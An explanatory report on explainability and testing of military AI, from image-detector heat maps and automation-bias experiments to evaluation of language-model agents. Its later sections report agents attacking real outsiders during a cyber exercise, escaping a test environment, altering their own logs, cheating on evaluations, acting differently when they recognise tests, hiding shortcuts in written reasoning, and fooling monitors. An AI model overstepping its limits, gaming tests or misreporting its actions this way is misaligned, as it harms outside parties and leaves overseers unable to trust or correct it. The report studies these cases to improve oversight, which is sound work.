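Heat maps that rate every pixel separately tend to look like scattered noise, so many developers prefer a method called Grad-CAM. The later layers of a vision model produce coarse grids of numbers, and each grid shows where the model responds to some pattern, such as wheel-like shapes. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly the score depends on it, adds the grids together, and stretches the result over the picture. The map is therefore only as fine as the grid. If each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is common, a truck 10 pixels long in the invented detector's video fits inside one cell, and the map can't separate it from the ground around it.

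Feature attribution divides the score among named features. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The value for feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, v(S) is the model's score when given only the features in the set S, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i. The formula averages the gain in score from adding feature i over every possible order of adding the features.

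Suppose a picture for the invented detector has two features, a truck's outline and the dust plume behind it. The score is 0.10 with both hidden, 0.40 with only the outline visible, 0.50 with only the plume, and 0.90 with both. Then:

outline = ½ × (0.40 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.35

plume = ½ × (0.50 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.45

The values add up to 0.80, the rise from 0.10 to 0.90, and the plume's value is larger than the truck's. But the values depend on how the software hides a feature. Painting the plume grey, for example, might make it look like more dust. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of features. A picture divided into 20 regions has about a million possible sets, so practical software runs a sample of them and estimates the rest.

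Other software retrieves similar past cases. It takes the list of numbers that a late layer of the model produces for the new picture and finds the training pictures with the closest lists. For the invented bus, it might retrieve five armoured vehicles in badly compressed video, and an analyst could notice that the pictures have little in common except their blur. The match shows which pictures the model treats as similar, but it doesn't prove that those five caused the error.

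A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the picture that would change the output. For example, removing a shadow might remove the mark. An unrestricted search usually finds a faint pattern of altered pixels that no person could see, so the explanation is correct but doesn't help the user. Designers therefore restrict the search to changes people can recognise, and the explanation depends partly on which changes they allow.

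Engineers can also avoid after-the-fact explanations by using a model simple enough to read, such as the hand-written rule that counts any hot rectangle over three metres long as a vehicle. The rule itself is a complete and exact account of how the model decides. But the system must first extract the length and temperature from the pixels, and if a neural network does this, that step is still opaque.

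### Checking an explanation against the model

Engineers can test a heat map by copying the model, replacing the copy's weights with random numbers layer by layer, and drawing the map again for the same picture. The copy has lost what the model learned, so its map should look quite different. Guided backpropagation, which produces attractively sharp maps, does badly on this test because it largely traces edges in the picture. An analyst who used it with the invented detector could see the same neat outline of a truck whether or not the detector worked.

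Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model's weights. A stricter test covers the highlighted pixels and measures how far the model's score falls. If covering the top tenth of the pixels lowers the hypothetical detector's score from 0.71 to 0.20, and covering a random tenth lowers it only to 0.65, the map has highlighted pixels that matter to the score. Some of the fall may still come from the patches used to cover the pixels, because the model never trained on partly covered images.

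Engineers can get around this problem by training a copy of the detector to rely on a feature they chose. They train it on pictures in which every vehicle has a small white square beside it, confirm that it misses vehicles without the square, and check whether the map highlights the square. This is a good test of the method, but it gives weaker evidence about the maps of the model in service, because the engineers didn't choose the features that model relies on.

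The usual measure of a simpler model that imitates the opaque one is how often the two agree. This measure can make the imitation look better than it is. Suppose it agrees with the invented detector on 95 of 100 frames, and the detector is wrong on 10 of them. If all five disagreements fall among those 10, the imitation gives the wrong account of half the detector's errors, which are the cases that most need explaining.

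### How often researchers test explanations on people

Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people, according to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). The team, at a Pentagon-funded laboratory, worked with a librarian to search titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large research database. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 also contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Three people scored each of the 253 and set aside 16 as off topic. Of the other 237, 128 included some kind of test with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

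This share is better read as a minimum than as an estimate. Suh and colleagues treated the other 18,001 papers as untested without scoring them, and their published search terms don't include "user study", a common name for such a test. They argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. But the share was considerably higher in two smaller surveys they cite, at about one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences and 8 of 25 papers on explaining systems that learn by trial and reward. By any of these counts, most methods reach potential buyers without being tested on users.

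Many of the existing tests are weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and many measured only whether participants found the system explainable, or compared the new explanation with an obviously bad one. A better test has people predict what the system will do. In an experiment described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants study five examples of an image classifier's behaviour and then predict its output on seven new pictures, over three rounds. The participants are online workers, paid $1.40 for a few minutes. The invented contract's explainability requirement calls for a test of this kind with trained analysts.

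### A faithful account that people misread

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, examined whether readable models also need such a test, using signal temporal logic, a notation for exact rules about what must be true and when. A formula might state that a robot must stay two squares away from any opponent for the first 20 steps. Researchers often call such rules interpretable, but Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had tested it on people other than the papers' own authors.

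In one experiment, 62 adults saw a game of capture the flag on a grid, with a rule for the blue team's robots. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, whether some permitted plan could lose, or whether no plan could obey the rule. Each person judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers. On average, they got 45% right. Every permitted plan would win in half of the cases, so someone who chose that answer every time would have scored about 50%.

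Participants did worst in the most important case, when a rule permitted a losing plan, and were wrong more often than right. Translating the formula into English or drawing it as a decision tree made no significant difference. People who knew this kind of logic did somewhat better, but they also tended to be overconfident. Only 13 of the 62 participants rated themselves as familiar with it, and a grid game is very different from a battlefield. Still, the rules were exact, so unfaithful explanations can't account for participants misjudging what the rules allowed.

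### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA funded the largest military effort to find out whether explanations help. Teams in the four-year programme, which finished its first year in May 2018, measured users' understanding, trust and task performance, according to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019). Turek's DARPA presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reports that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies, 1,900 of them guided by researchers and the rest unsupervised.

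According to Turek's summary, users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to add something. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were especially useful in unusual cases, but the effort of reading them could make performance worse. The summary doesn't give the sizes of these effects, so a programme office couldn't use it to judge whether an explanation would be worth an analyst's time.

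One study from the programme shows that understanding a model and doing the job are different skills. Software explained its findings on chest scans by showing radiologists similar examples, and they became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had a collapsed lung. Similarly, an analyst could learn exactly when the invented detector will mark a vehicle and still not know whether a vehicle is there.

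Developers got some of the programme's clearest gains. One technique compared the evidence behind a classifier's decision with the evidence it had used in training and corrected some of its errors, which raised accuracy on pictures of similar aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%. Another tool helped people find poisoned classifiers, and as of September 2020 a person using it did better than automated detectors. A developer who sees something suspicious in an explanation can alter the input and run the model again, which an analyst with 46 marks waiting cannot do.

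### Why a persuasive explanation can do harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. People with this bias may act on a wrong output or fail to act because the system gave no alert. In one experiment the report describes, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work.

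An explanation could counter this by exposing a bad reason for the output, but it can also simply make the output look better supported. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarises a study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. Those who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept the recommendation, even when it was wrong.

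The total number of good decisions can hide this effect. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, an explanation makes analysts more willing to accept any mark. The detector is right on 90 of 100 marks in clear air and 50 of 100 in dust.

| Display | Correct marks accepted | Wrong marks accepted | Good decisions per 100, clear air | Good decisions per 100, dust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 30% | 79 | 75 |
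| Explanation | 90% | 60% | 85 | 65 |

With the explanation, good decisions in clear air rise from 79 to 85, but analysts also pass on six wrong marks instead of three. At these acceptance rates, the explanation increases the number of good decisions only when the detector is right on more than 75% of its marks. It does the most harm in dust, when analysts most need to be sceptical. A trial should therefore report acceptance of correct and wrong marks separately.

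DARPA's finding that explanations help more when the AI is wrong seems to contradict what Bansal and colleagues found. Both could be right if the effect depends on whether users know enough to check the explanation. A birdwatcher told that a model recognised a robin by its blue breast will reject the answer, but someone who has never seen a robin may find the detail convincing.

Who takes part also affects the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks that suited their work. Findings from online workers may therefore exaggerate the problem among trained analysts, though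 analysts also work under pressures that were absent from these studies. These include time pressure, which increased reliance on automation in some experiments and reduced it in others, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026).

### Experiments with military users

Recent experiments with military users found less blind trust in AI than many critics expected. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from an earlier survey in nine countries.

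In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. For the trials in which the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets were volunteers and the surveys took place three years apart, so it is uncertain whether military training explains the gap.

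The cadets also paid attention to testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The description made almost no difference to the public's answers. The cadets' response is encouraging if such descriptions are true. But the researchers varied the accuracy of the advice independently of the description, so a false claim of extensive testing would presumably have had the same effect.

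Kahn and colleagues also count cadets as rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, and conclude that undue distrust was much more common than undue trust. The 44.4% figure is probably too high. The analysis covers 516 trials, about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice, so it seems to count cadets as rejecting the advice even when their first answer was already right and they had nothing to change.

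Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 officer cadets in Australia watch video clips as if operating a remote gun and decide whether to shoot (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Some clips carried labels like those of an object detector, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference.

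The cadets had plenty of room to improve. If the model is a standard logit, its coefficients for the sharper version of the first set of clips imply that cadets decided correctly about nine times in ten when the person carried a rifle, but only about three times in ten when the person carried a camera. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore every label. With 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. And because a label such as "camera" comes with no reason, the result shows little about explanations.

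The closest test of explanations in targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026). Its two experiments presented 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of a real targeting aid, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were averse to the AI's advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explanatory features reduced this aversion and, according to the abstract, led participants to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which he conducted with two colleagues. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, but more detailed information closed the gap. He reports no evidence of automation bias and cautions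 that this is a single study with clear limitations.

Closing that gap is an improvement only if the AI's recommendations are sound. An explanation could also close the gap by making people as willing to approve a bad strike on AI advice as on an officer's advice. Approval rates alone can't distinguish this from better judgment, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations help people catch errors.

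None of these experiments reproduces months of work with a system that is nearly always right. About half of the advice at West Point was wrong, which would make people careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids. As the hypothetical detector improves, its analysts get less practice in rejecting its marks.

### Is tested performance enough?

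These results bear on a long-running dispute over whether military AI needs to be explainable. One side holds that tested performance and training matter more than explanations. Commanders already act on reports from scouts whose thoughts nobody can inspect, because they know the scouts' training and record. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* questions whether ethical use requires seeing inside the machine, and quotes the opposing demand for "a clear insight into the AI black box". The British position is largely on the first side, since it accepts testing where no explanation in human terms is possible.

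Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, call the goal "justified confidence", meaning trust based on evidence from tests. They propose making it one of five conditions for fielding a system; another is the readiness of its users. They accept that full explanation may be impossible, but still want assessors to ask whether a system is adequately transparent or gives a rationale for its outputs. This is a sensible compromise, though someone still has to decide what counts as adequate.

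The West Point results offer this side some support, since cadets responded to claims about testing. A 25-person study summarised in *A Comprehensive Perspective* also offers some support. It found that people understood a model better when its errors were less random, as with a detector that reliably misses vehicles in deep shade.

The argument for explanations starts from responsibility. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds most states but not the United States, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A detector's average accuracy isn't enough to verify a particular target. If the hypothetical detector mislabels 1 bus in 50 as an armoured vehicle, the commander still doesn't know whether the armoured vehicle it reports tonight is really a bus. Marijan describes accountability as one aim of explainable AI, and asks how much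 an operator must understand to be clearly answerable for what a system helped to do. She also notes a broader doubt about whether opaque models should be used in safety-critical settings at all.

This argument gives strong grounds for thinking people need reasons, but it doesn't show that they need an account of the model's calculations. In the invented bus case, a note that the depot entry was two years old would have helped the analyst more than any heat map, because it would have given them something to check outside the model. The same may be true of Minab, if the press reports about outdated target data are right.

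*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026), a hospital case study, suggests the same. It followed a team developing a system that predicts cerebral palsy from videos of infants. Standard explanation methods had not satisfied the clinicians, but a simple graph of the predictions did, because they could compare it with their own assessment. Sporsem and colleagues connect this to Tim Miller's proposal that AI should present evidence for and against several possibilities instead of defending one answer. The study shows what the clinicians were willing to trust. It could hardly show whether the graph helped them catch mistakes, because it involved only three clinicians and nine infants, and only about one in ten infants in such screening has the condition.

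Users also need time to weigh the evidence for and against. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that last-minute human overrides are the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat, because time is short and information is incomplete. If so, explanations will help more while staff are still developing a target, hours or days before a strike, than when someone is about to press "accept".

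An experiment could settle part of this dispute. Three groups of trained analysts would see the same marks, some right and some wrong. One group would see only the marks, another would also see how often the detector errs in those conditions, and the third would see an explanation of each mark. Researchers would compare how many wrong marks each group accepted, then repeat the trial after the detector became less reliable. *From Transparency to Trust*, a doctoral project at Tilburg University on explaining object detection in military settings, includes a planned experiment on whether explanations support trust or encourage over-reliance as reliability changes.

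## Do these methods work for large language models and AI agents?

Most of these tests, records and explanations assume a system like the invented detector, which has one task and, for nearly every frame, one correct answer that a person can label. A large language model learns from huge amounts of text to produce more text. The same model can draft a supply request and compare intelligence reports, and nobody can list the acceptable answers in advance. The vendor may replace the model every few months, and the buyer often sees neither its training data nor its weights. The Pentagon's AI testing manual excludes generative models, so testers cannot simply follow its procedures.

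An AI agent is a language model with tools. Software runs the model in a loop, in which the model requests an action, such as a search, receives the result and requests the next action, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Suppose the hypothetical detector becomes one of an agent's tools. An analyst asks what has changed at a depot since yesterday, and the agent searches the video archive, opens the map layer, runs the detector on new frames and drafts a message to the targeting cell. If this takes 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the agent never repairs a mistake, it gets the whole task right 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of the time. Real agents repair some mistakes, so testers have to score whole tasks as well as single steps.

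Testers also have to repeat each task, because the same prompt can produce different answers. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave a cybersecurity exercise to Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise only three times would have had an almost even chance of seeing no such actions.

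### Leaked questions and free-text answers

Benchmark leakage occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or close copies of them. For example, a model that would answer 60% of a 200-question benchmark correctly without leakage, but has memorised 50 of the questions, will score (50 + 0.6 × 150) / 200 = 70%. It would beat a better model that scores 65% without having memorised any.

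A buyer who can't see the training data can't look for the overlap, but can rewrite the questions, changing names, places and numbers so that the right answers change too. If the model's score fell from 70% on the original questions to 60% on the rewritten ones, that would suggest memorisation, provided the new questions are no harder than the old ones.

Agents can also find answers during the test, for instance by searching the internet for a published solution. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber ability. Running the test on a network with no internet connection stops such searches but doesn't stop the model from using answers it has memorised.

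Software can check some answers exactly, such as a grid reference. It can also check whether a document the model cites exists, and whether the model invents an answer when asked about a depot that doesn't exist. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites the HalluLens benchmark, on which models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. When asked about things that don't exist, they invented answers up to 94% of the time. HalluLens dates from April 2025, so these figures describe models that vendors have since replaced. The wide range is still a good reason for a programme to test models on its own tasks instead of taking a reliability figure from a general benchmark.

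A summary of six intelligence reports has no single correct wording, so someone has to grade it. Experts are slow, and many harnesses therefore use a second language model as the grader, with a list of points that a good answer must contain. If the grader passes a share *a* of the good answers and a share *b* of the bad ones, then:

true share of good answers = (observed pass rate − b) / (a − b)

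A grader that passes 98% of good answers and 30% of bad ones would pass 80% of all answers when only 73.5% are good. To find these two rates, experts have to grade a sample of the same answers, and they have to repeat this for each new model. If a new version writes more fluently, the grader may pass more of its bad answers, and the harness would record an improvement that didn't happen.

### When a model recognises the test

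A behavioural test is informative only if the model would act much the same way outside it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined the July incident for AISI and built 100 simulated exercises to see how common such conduct was. In each, a model had a permitted target but could also attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. Later Anthropic models did so in at most 1%.

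The later models may have behaved better because they were better trained, or because they more often recognised that they were being tested. They wrote much more often than Mythos 5 that the exercise might be a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test could behave worse elsewhere. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. AISI can't settle the question from the scores alone, and it lacks the information about training that might help.

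Recognising a test can also make a model's score look worse than it should. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, and it might have been more careful had it treated them as real. This does little to excuse its behaviour, because in the July incident Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real. The advice seems especially sound for armed forces, because they rehearse on much of the software they use in operations, and an agent that mistakes an operation for an exercise could do serious damage.

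Testers can make a test harder for an agent to recognize by making it resemble ordinary work. This takes some care. UK AISI reported in April 2026 that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity. For the hypothetical agent, testers could rerun last month's real requests with the original documents and network names, and discard the resulting messages.

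It also helps to compare runs in which the model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools that examine internal activity found signs of this in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests of an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

### What an agent log must hold

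A decision record for the invented detector covers one frame and one box. An agent's log has to cover the whole sequence of steps, because a mistake may begin with a document the agent opened 80 steps before anything visibly went wrong. The log entries below are invented.

| Log entry | Invented example | Use after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Standing instructions and the analyst's question, word for word | Establishes what the instructions allowed |
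| Model | Vendor's version name, settings, date | Identifies the relevant test results |
| Retrieved documents | Map entry for the depot, two years old, with its hash | Reveals outdated facts or planted instructions |
| Tool calls | Archive search, its exact wording, all 14 results | Separates what the agent did from what it wrote about it |
| Permissions | Could read the archive and save drafts, but not send | Reveals whether a control failed or nobody had set one |
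| Summaries | The agent's summary of steps 1 to 60, with the text it replaced | Reveals which facts dropped out |
| Approvals | Account 17 approved the draft with coordinates and sources on screen | Establishes what the approver could check |

Designers could easily overlook the summaries that agents work from during long tasks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary. If the summary in the invented case omits the age of the depot's map entry, the agent will treat the entry as current in every later step.

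The log should record the permissions in force, which may differ from those in the instructions. In four earlier incidents, Anthropic's models had instructions stating that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Permissions also limit the harm a model can do when it misbehaves. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and the same reasoning applies to a headquarters network.

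An agent with access to its own log may alter it. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that METR, an independent evaluator, later found that the agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it checked. The changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better forgeries. Logs should therefore be kept where the agent can't access them and include records of network traffic, which the agent doesn't write. UK AISI's own incident was discovered because security staff noticed unusual data transfers, according to its *Incident Report*.

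Large logs can be searched, but a search can miss incidents. Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant files, then searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The agent had overlooked a set of files that contained a fourth. A second search covered 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and a model reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. A field recording whether each run had a live internet connection would have made the first search much easier.

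With good logs, researchers can also replay an agent's failure. Järviniemi and colleagues took the record of the July attack and stopped it just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. To the summary from which the model would continue, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model carry on with simulated tools, so that it could do no harm. It continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Like swapping the map layer in the invented bus case, this experiment gives evidence about causes.

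None of these methods work if the model is no longer available. METR could not query the main model in the OpenAI incident, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

### Why written reasoning is not a reliable explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is output from the same network as the answer, and it may leave out the calculation that produced the answer. An officer who reads it may take it as an explanation even when that calculation is missing.

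Training can widen the gap between what a model writes in its reasoning and what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning credit without doing the task properly) also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

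If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start, about 89 mentioned and 11 unmentioned, there were 126 by the end, about 80 mentioned and 46 unmentioned. Anyone counting only the mentioned shortcuts would have reported a 10% improvement, although the unmentioned ones had roughly quadrupled. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, so the pressure probably caused the change. A military buyer who rewards a vendor for reasoning that looks clean could produce the same effect.

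Asking the model directly doesn't solve the problem. With enough of the added information, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would harm a real person, yet it continued when the task resumed. Its answers also contained bad arguments, such as treating a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the software's maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. They suspect that training which favours finishing tasks is responsible, but their evidence is indirect. They also report that a monitor Anthropic used would probably have missed a similar incident, because the written reasoning made the actions look justified.

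Written reasoning can still be useful. The AISI team considered it crucial to understanding the incident. OpenAI said that if its current monitor of written reasoning had been running, it would have alerted security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Investigators can use the reasoning as a source of leads to check, as they would a witness statement.

A test harness can help check whether an agent's stated reasons are the real ones. If the invented agent writes that it flagged the depot because the vehicle count rose from 3 to 11, a tester can change the 11 back to 3 and run the request 50 times with each count. If the agent flags the depot about equally often, the count was not the reason.

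Written reasoning is also becoming less informative in some new models. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Anthropic models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### What interpretability tools offer

Researchers can instead examine activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it works. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that compresses activations into readable English and then tries to rebuild them from that text. If it can rebuild them, the text must carry much of their information, but it may also contain plausible details that match nothing in the model. Investigators would have to check these details by experiment, just as they check written reasoning.

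Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on deployed models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. Anthropic's team has largely moved from trying to explain whole networks to safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A defence ministry would be unwise to assume, when writing requirements, that it will soon be possible to explain fully how a model works.

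These tools also need access to the model's internals. A buyer of a hosted model has to ask the vendor to run them, and a monitor built for the vendor's computers may not be available on a classified network. A buyer who holds the weights can run the tools but needs specialists to interpret the results. The invented system's analyst could not use even a perfect tool of this kind to check whether the map entry was still true.

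### What fits into 30 days

In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon aims to deploy new frontier models within 30 days of public release, or about 21 working days. The schedule below is a hypothetical example for an agent that has to pass 400 test tasks.

| Work | Can software do it? | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Install the model on a classified network, check permissions | Partly | 5 |
| Run each task ten times | Yes | 2 |
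| Two experts grade an answer to each task | Partly | 7 |
| Red team attacks the agent | Partly | 10 |
| Write the report and decide | No | 3 |
| Trial with 84 analysts | No | 30 or more |

Software can rerun old failures, questions with known answers, scripted attacks and attempts to exceed permissions. At ten minutes each, 4,000 of these automated runs take 667 hours, or 33 hours if 20 copies of the model run at once. The grading takes five experts seven days, at 15 minutes an answer and six hours a day. If the experts grade while the red team works, everything except the trial with analysts takes 20 days.

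A fairly serious test fits within the target, but only if nothing goes wrong. If the red team finds a dangerous fault on the sixteenth day, the programme can't retrain a vendor's model. It can remove one of the agent's tools, restrict who uses the agent or miss the target. Kane and Chaudhry argue that compressing evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped. They also report that in May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in testing capacity. If each vendor released a model every two months, the invented programme would have to test an average of four a month, which would take about seven expert graders and two red teams, all working full time.

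UK AISI has published a tool that can reduce the amount of testing by continuing tests where the results are uncertain and stopping where they are already precise. Shortening individual runs is riskier. The institute found that agents' measured ability changes when they get more computing time, so a short run may miss harmful abilities as well as useful ones.

The 30-day target also depends on what vendors choose to release. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety measures could catch up. The 30 days don't begin while a model stays inside the company, and testers can use the pause to study the models already in service.

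### The case for continuous evaluation

A good reply to the timing problem is that a long test before release is the wrong method for a product that changes so often, because a six-month trial might describe a model that the vendor had already replaced. Kane and Chaudhry say that testing once and deploying indefinitely is obsolete for generative AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for relying less on a single test before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. Live monitoring also covers the conditions of real use, which no test harness can fully reproduce.

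This reply is persuasive for errors that are frequent, easy to notice and easy to undo. A badly worded supply request wastes a few minutes of someone's time, and programme staff could learn a lot from a few hundred of them. The reply is much less persuasive for rare and serious errors, which monitoring detects only after they have happened.

Suppose 100 people each make 20 requests a day to the hypothetical agent, and 1 request in 10,000 leads to a dangerous action. The programme would need about 30,000 requests, or 15 days of use, for a 95% chance that at least one such action occurs. If reviewers check a random 1% of requests, they would need 1,500 days to have the same chance of reviewing one. Automated monitors can choose which requests people should review, but a monitor that relies on the agent's written reasoning may miss cases where that reasoning makes a bad action look acceptable.

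Permissions should therefore grow with the evidence. The invented agent might spend its first month only reading the archive, then draft messages for an analyst to check. It might get permission to send routine messages much later, if at all. Each new version would go back to the first stage until it passed the automated tests and a short red-team exercise. Approvals would also expire after a fixed period, because a system that was ready at deployment can later become unready, as Browne and Bailey point out.

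Such a scheme needs permanent staff, whereas a single test needs staff for a few weeks. Presidential Memorandum 11 made assurance one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry note that it did not name an office to do the work or direct any funding to it.

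## How far do deployed systems meet the requirements?

The Pentagon publishes little about how its AI performs in service, so the best public evidence on whether systems meet the requirements comes from auditors. *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by GAO, Congress's audit agency, reviews "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO surveyed ten Pentagon components about one use of AI each. The components were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

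A 2021 memorandum sets out six tenets of Responsible AI, which call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. The tenets are less binding than the Pentagon's testing manual. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described the memorandum as "not a department instruction" in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A project could therefore ignore the tenets without necessarily breaking a rule.

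### Ten uses of AI out of at least 378

The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, and GAO updated its descriptions of the ten cases to March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Four said none matched the Responsible AI tenets |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
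| Operational risks | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had established them in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to establish them in guidance |

A requirement can be strict without matching the tenets. If the invented detector had to find 90% of vehicles in clear air, its programme might still report no match, because nobody chose that number with the tenets in mind. But a contractor has to do only what the contract requires, so for those four systems, following the tenets would depend on somebody choosing to do so.

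The three "don't know" answers about monitoring are more worrying. The testing manual had been in force for six months when the survey began, and it requires programme managers to set criteria that trigger new tests of a fielded system. Managers can't apply them to outputs that nobody monitors. There may be innocent explanations, since the manual excludes generative AI and Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage. If those explain the answers, the survey is also weaker evidence about deployed systems than the headlines suggested.

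The six officials who had found operational risks gave a more reassuring answer than those who had found none. A detector used in war always carries some risk, so an office that reports none has probably not looked hard or not yet started looking. GAO's counts don't distinguish between the two cases.

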